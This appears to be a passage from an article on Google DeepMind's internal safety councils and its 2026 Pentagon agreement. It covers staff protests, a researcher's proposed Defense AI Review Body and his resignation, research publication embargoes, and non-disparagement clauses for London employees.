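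Before Google signed, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse classified work, according to Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, told Bloomberg that the company had encouraged worried staff to trust its leaders, but that "it's all left very broad", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. If a council had published a decision on the contract, she would have had something more specific to examine.

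Google was under considerable pressure from its customer, the Pentagon, and from competitors. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Google's managers could reasonably have feared the same treatment. This pressure was on the company as a whole, and no published account shows that either council reviewed the agreement.

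### A proposal for another review body

Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years, tried to create an alternative before the deal by writing a 25-page plan for a Defense AI Review Body. The chief scientist would appoint its seven members, two of them from Google's cloud division, and members would step aside from decisions about their own deals. The body would be advisory and could delay a contract for at most ten days.

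Turner tried to make the advice harder to ignore by requiring openness inside the company. If managers overruled the body, a yearly report to all of Google's AI employees would disclose it. Managers also could not dissolve the body without advance notice and a list of unresolved problems. Neither of the existing councils is known to have such protection. He also proposed letting the body appeal to Alphabet's board, but he included that power partly as a concession to offer in negotiations, because he expected resistance.

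On 1 April Turner sent the plan to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy employees evaluate it. By Turner's account, they did not reply until he reminded them, and one then referred him to junior colleagues, who liked the plan but told him he would not hear back for months. Google signed the agreement before the end of April. Turner acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate complication he didn't know about, and readers have only his account of the private conversations.

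His account of those weeks includes appeals to Dean, Hassabis and the policy staff, but no review by the RSC or the AGI Safety Council. He was a safety researcher urgently looking for someone to examine a contract, so he might have been expected to try the councils if he thought they had authority over it. He may have approached them and left it out of his account, since he said little about private discussions.

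The plan was also weak because it relied on one powerful person to protect the reviewer, and that protection could end quickly. Turner made the chief scientist responsible for the whole arrangement because he hoped Dean would take the job, but Dean left Google in August.

Turner resigned in June over the Pentagon agreement, and Axios found that several employees had publicly given the same reason for leaving. London staff had begun campaigning for union recognition in May. The union would cover about 1,000 people, according to Fortune (2026), and the staff want Google to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through ACAS, the British conciliation service. The clearest harm to the councils is the loss of people like Turner, whose research can help a reviewer understand how a model might go wrong.

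### Papers and the right to criticise

Commercial competition has also affected what researchers may publish. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made its review of research papers stricter, partly to keep useful findings from competitors. The policy reportedly included a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI. Google has not said whether the RSC takes part in this review, though the council's probable predecessor assessed papers for ethical problems. If the RSC does take part, it would be protecting Google's business as well as the public, and an author might not know which was the reason for a delay.

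Many employees in London have also signed agreements not to disparage the company. The *Washington Post* reported in November 2026 that these agreements still apply after employees leave. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. One employee said that if Google could not enforce the clause, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

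Google replied that it had always encouraged open discussion of safety and did not plan to enforce the clause against former employees. The A.V. Club reports that Google has begun removing the clause from new contracts but has not changed the old ones. Turner's long public criticism shows that departing employees can speak, though he worked in California and his contract may have been different. The longest-serving employees, who probably know most about the councils' early decisions, are the most likely to have the old terms. A former RSC member in London who wanted to describe a review that went badly might have to rely on Google's statement that it does not plan to enforce the clause.
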